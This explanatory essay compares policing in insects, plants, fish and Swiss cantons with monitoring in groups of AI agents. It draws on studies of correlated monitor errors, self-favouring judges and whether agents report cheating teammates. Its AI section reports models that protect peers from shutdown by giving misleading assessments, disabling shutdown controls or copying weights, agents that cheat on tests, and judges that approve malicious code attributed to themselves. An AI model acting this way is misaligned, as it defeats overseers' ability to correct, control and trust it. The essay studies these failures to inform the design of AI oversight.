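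Relatedness favours policing that lowers the enforcer's own fitness if the benefits go to relatives, but it disfavours punishing relatives. Both effects apply when a honeybee worker destroys a nephew and makes room for a brother.

### Plants that restrict carbon to useful partners

Legumes such as peas and clover are clear examples of enforcement without kinship. They house soil bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, small swellings on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which the plant needs, and the plant supplies carbon compounds in return. Fixing nitrogen uses the bacteria's resources, so a strain that fixes less might have more left for reproduction.

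Screening at the start cannot keep out all such strains. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* explains that bacteria that fix no nitrogen can acquire the signalling genes needed to enter the plant, and that useful strains can lose the ability to fix nitrogen through mutation. Cheating is also much more likely to arise in the bacteria than in their hosts, because bacteria divide within hours while the hosts take months or years to reproduce. The plant in this study, a relative of alfalfa, responds to bacteria that fix no nitrogen by repressing symbiotic functions and activating its defences.

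Biologists distinguish between choosing partners when nodules form and sanctioning them afterwards. *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* reports that in another legume, the bacteria's success inside the plant depends on whether they fix nitrogen. According to the 2020 review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, however, it was still unclear whether plants actively penalise inefficient nodules or instead form more and larger nodules with better strains.

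Two 2026 studies of peas add evidence for sanctions. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* finds that the resources a nodule receives depend on how well its bacteria can fix nitrogen. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* finds that the plants sanction less effective strains under some conditions, and that they sanction whole nodules rather than single bacterial cells, so a less effective strain might escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with a better one.

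The plant is not related to its bacteria, and it can benefit from sanctioning them without having any relatives nearby. Sanctions save carbon that the plant can use for its own growth or for more productive nodules. The plant gets the full benefit of this saving, whereas a member of a group of *N* strangers receives only 1/*N* of what its policing adds to the group's output. Sanctions can therefore benefit the plant even if it houses an enormous number of bacteria.

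This kind of enforcement can evolve without kin selection, and the broader survey by Ågren and colleagues includes many similar cases. But evidence that a plant benefits directly from enforcement does not show that honeybee workers do.

### Fish that punish idle helpers

*Nepotism mediates enforced cooperation in asymmetric negotiations* (García-Ruiz and Taborsky, 2024) reports a more direct test, which varied both kinship and enforcement in one species, the Lake Tanganyika cichlid fish *Neolamprologus pulcher*. In this species, smaller fish help a breeding pair look after its eggs, and only some of these helpers are related to the breeders. Breeders attack helpers that do too little and may drive them out, so unrelated helpers can benefit from helping if it lets them stay in a safe territory.

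Each group had a breeding pair and one helper, either related or unrelated to them. The day after the female laid her eggs, the researchers covered the breeding shelter with a mesh that only the helper could pass through. They then ran four trials in each group, in random order and at least two hours apart. For the first 30 minutes, the helper either could still reach the eggs or was shut out by a finer mesh. It then had access in every trial, while the breeders either swam freely or were confined so that they could not attack it. The four trials covered all combinations of these conditions.

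Breeders attacked both related and unrelated helpers more when the mesh prevented them from helping, though they attacked related helpers less than unrelated ones. When helpers could reach the eggs again, those that had been shut out increased their care, but only if the breeders were free to attack them. This is good evidence that coercion caused the increase, because the helpers whose breeders were confined had been idle for just as long.

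In the final phase, related helpers cared for the eggs in 89 per cent of trials, compared with 70 per cent for unrelated helpers. But relatives were less likely than non-relatives to make up for a period of enforced idleness. They also dug less sand out of the breeding shelter. Digging is the most strenuous form of help and raises a fish's metabolic rate about sixfold.

García-Ruiz and Taborsky interpret this to mean that breeders demand help from all helpers, including their own offspring, but punish relatives less. This could be because relatives help more willingly, as Frank's model would suggest, or because harming relatives reduces a breeder's inclusive fitness more, as Gardner and West found. The experiment somewhat favours the second explanation. During the 30 minutes without access to the eggs, related and unrelated helpers were equally idle, yet breeders attacked relatives less.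 Breeders were also gentler with relatives before the mesh was changed, when both kinds of helper provided similar amounts of egg care.

The design has some weaknesses. The mesh kept breeders away from their eggs, which may itself have made them aggressive, although they were kept away in every condition. It could also have sheltered helpers from attack, but breeders were no less aggressive when helpers spent more time inside. The helpers were too young for the researchers to determine their sex, so the results may not apply to older helpers that compete with the breeders to reproduce.

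The fish therefore show that enforcement can work between unrelated animals, and that relatedness can weaken it. The breeders benefit directly because the eggs are their own. Such enforcement is closer to queen policing than to worker policing, since one powerful animal makes others help rear its offspring.

### Crime and police in Switzerland

In *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, Kümmerli (2011) looked for the same relationships among people. He compared the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which share a criminal code but have separate police forces. He measured selfishness by crimes per person and policing by police spending per person.

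He had no genetic data, so instead of relatedness he used an index of similarity, which was lower in cantons with more people and a larger share of foreigners. He reasoned that humans evolved in small groups containing many relatives and may still respond to signs of similarity, even where their neighbours are not kin. He also suggested that people in small, homogeneous places may behave better because they expect to meet again and care more about their reputations.

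The theory predicts that cantons with lower similarity will have more crime at a given level of policing and spend more on police. Both patterns appeared in 2005, 2007 and 2009. In 2009, similarity had a correlation of −0.81 with crime, controlling for police spending, and −0.54 with police spending.

The theory also predicts that policing reduces crime, but in each year the cantons that spent more on police had more crime, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77. Kümmerli attributes this to cantons spending more in response to crime, so he looked instead at how spending and crime changed between 2005 and 2007. Crime fell by an average of 3.6 offences per 1,000 people in the 16 cantons that increased spending and rose by 1.8 in the six that reduced it. The correlation between the change in spending and the change in crime was −0.44. This is better evidence that policing deters crime, though it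 comes from only 22 cantons over two years and does not rule out other causes.

His figures for individual cantons show how loosely similarity and policing are connected:

| Canton | Population | Foreigners | Police spending per person (francs) | Crimes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzell Innerrhoden | 15,700 | 10.0% | 242 | 27 |
| Uri | 35,300 | 9.4% | 606 | 30 |
| Thurgau | 244,800 | 21.0% | 228 | 46 |
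| Geneva | 453,300 | 38.7% | 794 | 141 |

Uri has few people, the smallest share of foreigners and little crime, yet it spends more on police per person than all but three other cantons. In a recalculation from all 26 cantons, police spending has a correlation of 0.59 with the share of foreigners but only 0.19 with the logarithm of population. The first correlation falls to 0.23 without the urban cantons of Geneva and Basel-Stadt.

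Crime could also explain the link between similarity and policing. Kümmerli controlled for policing when he compared similarity with crime, but not for crime when he compared similarity with policing. His published correlations imply that controlling for crime would change the correlation between similarity and policing from −0.54 to about +0.18. Less similar cantons thus spend more on police only to the extent that they have more crime. This is compatible with Frank's model, in which low relatedness favours policing because it leads to more selfishness. But we would also expect it if governments hire more police where there is more crime, without any evolved response to similarity.

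The comparison provides little evidence about relatedness because cities differ from rural cantons in wealth, age, tourism and commuting as well as in how similar their residents are, and a government's police budget is not an individual's decision to police. Kümmerli himself warns against drawing firm causal conclusions from these correlations. He suggests laboratory experiments that vary how similar people are and measure how much they cooperate and police.

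## Does the argument hold for uniform and diverse groups of AI agents?

AI agents also work in groups in which one member can cheat and the others can report it. An agent here is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that can also act by itself, for example by writing and running code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that such agents will interact and adapt to one another, and argues that groups of them create risks that a single agent does not.

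A developer can build a group of AI agents from copies of one model or from models made by different companies. In honeybees, a queen with many mates produces more diverse workers, and these workers police each other. This supports choosing a mixed group of AI agents only if the reason diversity favours policing in bees has a parallel in AI agents.

### What could play the part of relatedness?

Relatedness matters in insects because a gene for policing can spread through copies of itself in the policing worker's relatives. AI agents can be alike in several ways, but none of these similarities alone spreads policing in this way.

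Copies of one model share their weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, so they resemble clonal ants, which have a relatedness of 1. But an agent that reports a cheat leaves no more copies of itself than one that stays silent. Developers decide which models to copy, change or withdraw, and they may prefer models that report cheats whether the group is uniform or diverse. People therefore design or train AI policing, and agents gain no inclusive fitness from it.

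Models from different companies can also resemble each other because they learned from similar text by similar methods. This similarity does not determine whether they share goals. Even copies of the same model can work towards different goals if their users give them different instructions, and very different models can work towards the same goal.

Correlated behaviour comes closest to relatedness mathematically. In a public goods game that Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave to language models, each of two players receives 10 points a round and puts some of them into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players share it equally. A player that contributes one point gets back 0.8, so it loses 0.2 and gives the other player 0.8. If contributing one point goes with an average of *r* extra points from the other player, it brings in a further 0.8*r*. Contributing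 then pays when

0.8*r* > 0.2,

or when *r* is above 0.25. This is Hamilton's rule with correlation in place of relatedness. It applies if an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, or if developers choose between models by the points that groups of copies earn. An agent that takes the other player's choice as given loses 0.2 on every point it contributes, even against an exact copy.

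Long and Teplica told models either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves. In the two-player games, the second statement was false, and GPT-4o, for example, was playing Claude Sonnet 4. Being told they were playing themselves changed the models' average contributions by up to 4 points out of 10, but in no consistent direction. In the first study, three of the four models mostly gave less to a supposed copy when told to put the common good first, and more when told to put their own points first. The effects were smaller in a second study with different wording. When four real copies of Sonnet 4 played each other with cooperative instructions, they gave up to about 2.5 points more if they were told they were copies. Telling these models that they are playing copies thus affects how much they cooperate, but not in the regular way that relatedness would.

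Agents with identical weights do not necessarily treat each other equally either. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, built small societies of agents that all ran on the same model and divided them into groups with arbitrary names. The agents shared out points for ten rounds, then made decisions in which they could also keep points for themselves. The group name alone produced about 2 points of favouritism out of 10. The history of play added between 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested. When Chen wrote a false history in which an agent's own group favoured the other side, favouritism reversed in all 15, so the agents were following what they had seen their group do.

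### Diversity with a shared stake

In honeybees, diversity favours policing only because the policing workers value a third party, the queen's brood, above the cheat's offspring. The AI counterpart is a group of different agents that share a stake in the task or in the interests of their principal, the person or organisation they work for. Suppose an agent puts value *s* on the task and *a* on the cheat's success. If a report moves one unit of benefit from the cheat to the task, the reporting agent gains *s* − *a*, minus anything it loses by reporting. The values below are invented to show how a group's composition could matter.

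| Group | Value of the task (*s*) | Value of the cheat's success (*a*) | Gain from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that value the task and each other equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Different agents with a stake in the same task | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Different agents with little stake in the task | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Copies that value only the task | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Different agents working for one principal resemble a colony with one queen and many fathers. If each agent works for a different principal, the group is more like a colony with many unrelated queens, where workers have little reason to prefer one male egg to another.

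The last row has no equivalent in insects, because a worker's relatedness to her sisters determines her relatedness to their sons. A developer can try to train an agent's concern for the task separately from its concern for other agents. If that works, copies could police each other at least as readily as a mixed group would, and developers would not need diversity to create a motive for policing.

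The comparison also fails when copies share a bad goal. In a clonal ant colony, agreement about who should breed means there is no genetic conflict. Copies of a flawed model may agree with each other just as completely, but they are then in conflict with the principal, who is outside the group. None has a motive to report a cheat, because they all share its goal. A mixed group could help if its members have different flaws.

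### Willingness to report and ability to notice

Diversity could also improve policing by helping a group notice more errors. The insect argument explains why workers should be willing to eat other workers' eggs, but assumes that they can recognise those eggs. An AI agent must both notice a fault and be willing to report it, so the chance of a report is the chance that the agent notices the fault multiplied by the chance that it reports a fault it has noticed.

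Suppose three willing monitors check every piece of work, each misses 20 per cent of faults, and one alarm is enough to catch a fault. If their misses are independent, the group misses 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of faults. If the monitors are identical and always respond in the same way, the second and third add nothing, and the group misses 20 per cent.

Now suppose that their errors coincide half the time, meaning that the monitors act as one on half of the faults and independently on the rest. Together they miss

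0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%.

Adding more monitors of this kind hardly helps. Even a hundred of them would miss 10 per cent of the faults, because for half of the faults they would still either all catch the fault or all miss it.

Independent monitors also raise more false alarms than identical ones. If each monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound work, three identical monitors together flag 5 per cent, while three independent ones flag 14 per cent. A honeybee colony faces a similar problem, since every extra inspection of a cell is another chance for a worker to eat one of the queen's eggs by mistake.

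Monitors' unwillingness to report faults can cancel the benefit of diversity. If each monitor notices 80 per cent of faults but reports only half of those it notices, it fails to report 60 per cent. Three such monitors acting independently let 21.6 per cent through, slightly more than the 20 per cent missed by a single monitor that reports everything it notices. If all three are unwilling to report the same half of the faults, they let through just over 50 per cent, even if they notice faults independently.

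### Do different models make different mistakes?

The benefit of mixing models depends on how much their errors overlap, and the errors of models from different companies overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

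Having the same maker added only about 2 percentage points to this agreement in the first set and 7 in the second, after adjusting for accuracy and other traits. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when they had different makers and designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, combining monitors from different companies will help less as the monitors improve.

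Choosing the same wrong answer is not the same as both being wrong, so these figures do not fit directly into the monitor calculation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what the calculation needs. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, in 1,000 cases that 100 people had also judged. Each model disagreed with the human majority in 28 to 36 per cent of cases, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine therefore provided as much information as

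9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. All nine were wrong in 51 cases, whereas independence would predict fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8 per cent) and far below the 94 per cent expected from independent votes.

People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions. But when the same models chose the better of two answers, Kohli found a similar result, with the models equivalent to two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten openly available models, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges and had an average error correlation of 0.21. Changing the model family, the wording of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors.

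In the monitor calculation, the share of faults on which the monitors act as a single monitor equals the correlation between any two monitors' misses. We can therefore use the measured correlations to estimate how often three monitors that each miss 20 per cent of faults might all miss the same fault.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.8% |
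| 0.21 (as in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 4.8% |
| 0.39 (as in Kohli) | 8.3% |
| 0.50 | 10.4% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

These estimates are rough. Real monitors' errors may be more or less correlated than those of the judges in these tests. The estimates also assume that monitors switch between acting as one and acting independently, which real monitors do not do. With Kohli's error rates, this assumption predicts that all nine models would be wrong in about 13 per cent of cases, but the true figure was 5 per cent. If faults instead range smoothly from easy to hard to notice, a correlation of 0.39 means that all three monitors miss the same fault about 7 per cent of the time.

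Copies of a model also differ somewhat as monitors, because a language model can respond differently each time it does the same task. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each review ran in a new session without the original conversation. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 64 of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85. Two Opus 4.6 sessions shared 52 per cent of their findings, compared with 37 to 46 per cent for sessions of different models.

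Only part of this advantage comes from diversity, because GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. It found 64 errors in its first run, while the original model found 56, 37 and 29 in its three runs. On the 29 pieces with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model.

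The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair, because Song's program compared the reviews with descriptions in Korean and many of the original model's reviews were in English. Even so, the mixed pair found fewer errors than the 96 or so that two independent reviewers would have found between them, given how many each reviewer found alone.

### Favouritism or a shared blind spot?

AI judges often give higher marks to models like themselves, which looks like a worker sparing her sisters' eggs. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without showing them the correct answers. A judge's marks correlated with how similar the other model's mistakes were to its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers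 correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. When the same questions were multiple choice, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

This need not be favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct, even if it has no idea who wrote it. Kim and colleagues found this effect, with judges overrating less accurate models, especially those from the same maker. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested preferred answers from their own family, and that much of this preference was related to how likely the judge found the text. Neither shared mistakes nor a preference for familiar text requires any concern for the author.

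To isolate willingness, an experiment has to keep the work the same and change only whose work it appears to be. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models, which rated code and other actions such as sending confidential documents. The models were more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions when the code appeared as its own. The models also became worse at telling good code from bad: they rated working code above faulty code 99 per cent of the time in a new conversation, but 89 per cent of the time when they rated it in the same response in which they wrote it.

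Telling a model that it had written the code produced little bias by itself. A fresh copy is therefore a better monitor than the agent that did the work. Because both have the same weights, an explanation based on relatedness would predict no difference between them.

Other tests of labels mostly show small effects in recent models. Anthropic tested whether its Claude models rated a transcript higher if they believed Claude had written it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the results, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10 in Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but larger in the smaller Haiku 4.5. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that neither of two coding agents, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated its own company's code more favourably.

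*Truth or Tribe* (2026) found a stronger effect when agents played characters. The agents accepted wrong answers much more often from characters with a similar identity than from dissimilar ones, though the similarity was in the roles and not in the models. Chen's results suggest that such labels matter less when agents have something to lose by their choice. The effect of a group name fell from about 6 points to 2 once agents could keep points for themselves.

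### Do agents report each other?

AI agents are sometimes unwilling to act against one another, which is a problem whatever the cause. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models and found that all sometimes protected another model from being shut down, although nobody had told them to. The models gave misleading assessments, disabled shutdown controls or copied the other model's weights to another server, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They did this more for models that had cooperated with them.

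*Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* describes one of the tests, in which an agent marks 20 pieces of another agent's work, knowing that a low score will lead to that agent's removal. The work is bad enough to fail. The marking agent also has a record of their earlier collaboration, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The replication ran each condition 50 times on five models, and most tests showed the same trend as the original study, with more protection for more trusted partners. Some rates differed from the original, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash.

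The replication then replaced the AI partner with a human colleague who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested did not differ significantly in how much they protected humans and AI agents, so special loyalty to other AI systems is unlikely to be the main cause. Past cooperation was important, which suggests a cause closer to reciprocity than to kinship, although the replication did not test whether models treat copies of themselves differently from other models.

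Teams of copies gave a more encouraging result. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) formed 420 teams, each made up of three agents running on the same model. Each agent had a coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so honest code could not pass them all. A fourth teammate, whose messages the researchers had written, said it had cheated, said it had reported the bad test, or stayed silent.

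In teams where the fourth teammate admitted cheating, agents running on the two Claude models mentioned this in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports, compared with 0 to 20 per cent for agents running on the other five models. The cheat announced the offence in the team chat, so noticing it took little skill, and the gap probably reflects mostly what each model tends to report. Differences in diversity cannot explain the gap either, because every team consisted of agents running on one model plus one scripted teammate. Uniform teams can therefore report cheating readily, but whether they do can depend heavily on the model.

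The low rates do not prove that the other models were protecting the cheat, because the instructions told agents to work alone and did not ask them to report anyone. Some may have considered a teammate's conduct irrelevant to their report. Failing to police and protecting a cheat also look the same in insects, but developers can easily test the difference in AI agents by adding an instruction to report cheating.

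### Does policing make agents cheat less?

In the insect argument, policing reduces egg-laying because selection favours workers that do not waste effort laying eggs that others will eat. AI agents could respond to policing faster, either by anticipating a penalty or through training that penalises them when others catch them, but there is little evidence that they do so reliably.

Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor read the chat, to discourage agents from discussing their tasks, which the rules forbade. The warning doubled such discussion. In an earlier study by the same group, telling agents that an auditor would check their file changes had only a weak effect on cheating. A teammate's example seemed to work better than surveillance. When the fourth teammate was silent, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 55.7 per cent when it said it had reported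 the bad test and 66.2 per cent when it said it had cheated.

Economic games can let agents punish each other directly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents playing a public goods game choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not, and an agent must give up some of its own points to sanction another. According to Long and Teplica's summary, models trained to reason step by step often kept their points, while other models largely cooperated. Greater reasoning ability therefore does not guarantee cooperation, even when players can punish free riders.

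Sanctions must also reach the right target. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes another public goods game, in which players that contributed more were often punished more. A model with 32 billion parameters instead punished those that contributed little. Punishing generous players is like eating the queen's eggs and sparing the workers', and it would discourage the behaviour that policing should protect. Chen's agents were more accurate, since after a scandal involving one group member they gave that member fewer points but did not punish the rest.

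Diverse groups of agents might need more policing even if their members are no more willing to police. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten cooperation games. Most models cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves, and many cooperated less. This resembles the first half of Frank's argument, that low relatedness leads to more selfishness and so to more need for policing. The study did not test the second half, that agents then police more.

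### Which links have a counterpart?

The evidence supports some steps of the insect argument much better than others.

| Step in insects | Possible AI counterpart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More fathers make workers value each other's sons less | Agents value the success of different models less than that of copies | Inconsistent; labels have small or varying effects, and past cooperation matters more |
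| Workers still value the queen's sons as much | Different agents keep an equal stake in the task | Possible by design, but these studies did not vary the stake |
| This difference makes workers police | Mixed groups report cheats more willingly | None; willingness varies greatly between models even in uniform teams |
| Workers recognise worker-laid eggs | Agents notice each other's faults | Good; different models find partly different errors, but share many blind spots |
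| Policing leads to fewer laying workers | Reports and sanctions lead to less cheating | Weak; announced monitoring had little effect or an unintended one |

The strongest reason to mix models is therefore that different models notice different faults, which is not why extra fathers favour policing in honeybees. Mixing models also helps less than one would expect from the number of companies involved. An agent's willingness to police others seems to depend more on which model it uses and how that model was trained than on the mix of models in the group.

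An experiment could separate these effects by testing two models of similar ability, A and B, in all four combinations of police and cheat. The effect of likeness is the average reporting rate when each model polices its own copies, minus the average when each polices the other model. Comparing a team of copies with a single mixed team would not isolate this effect. If A reported 95 per cent of cheats and B reported 10 per cent, whichever model was cheating, a team of A's would report more than the mixed team and a team of B's would report less, even though likeness had no effect.

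The researchers would also need to vary the police agent's stake, by rewarding it either for the success of the shared task or only for its own part. In half of the trials they could point out the fault, so that only the agent's willingness to report it mattered. In the other half the agent would have to find the fault itself, and they could ask it separately afterwards whether it had noticed one it did not report. Ozer and colleagues took a step towards such a design by including 60 teams with agents from three companies. But only 20 of those teams had a scripted teammate that said it had cheated, and its message came from the researchers, not from one of the models.

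Experiments should vary policing independently of the mix of models. Researchers could randomly choose which groups can report or penalise cheats, then train all the groups for many rounds on tasks where cheating is tempting. Removing the penalties afterwards would be like an insect colony losing its queen. If the agents then began to cheat, the penalties had been restraining them, but if they stayed honest, training had probably changed what they do even when cheating would benefit them.

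If the insect argument applies to AI agents, they should report cheating by different models more often than cheating by copies of themselves, but only when they have a stake in the shared task. This difference should remain even when someone has pointed out the cheating to them. If it disappears, diversity helps agents notice cheating but does not make them more willing to report it.
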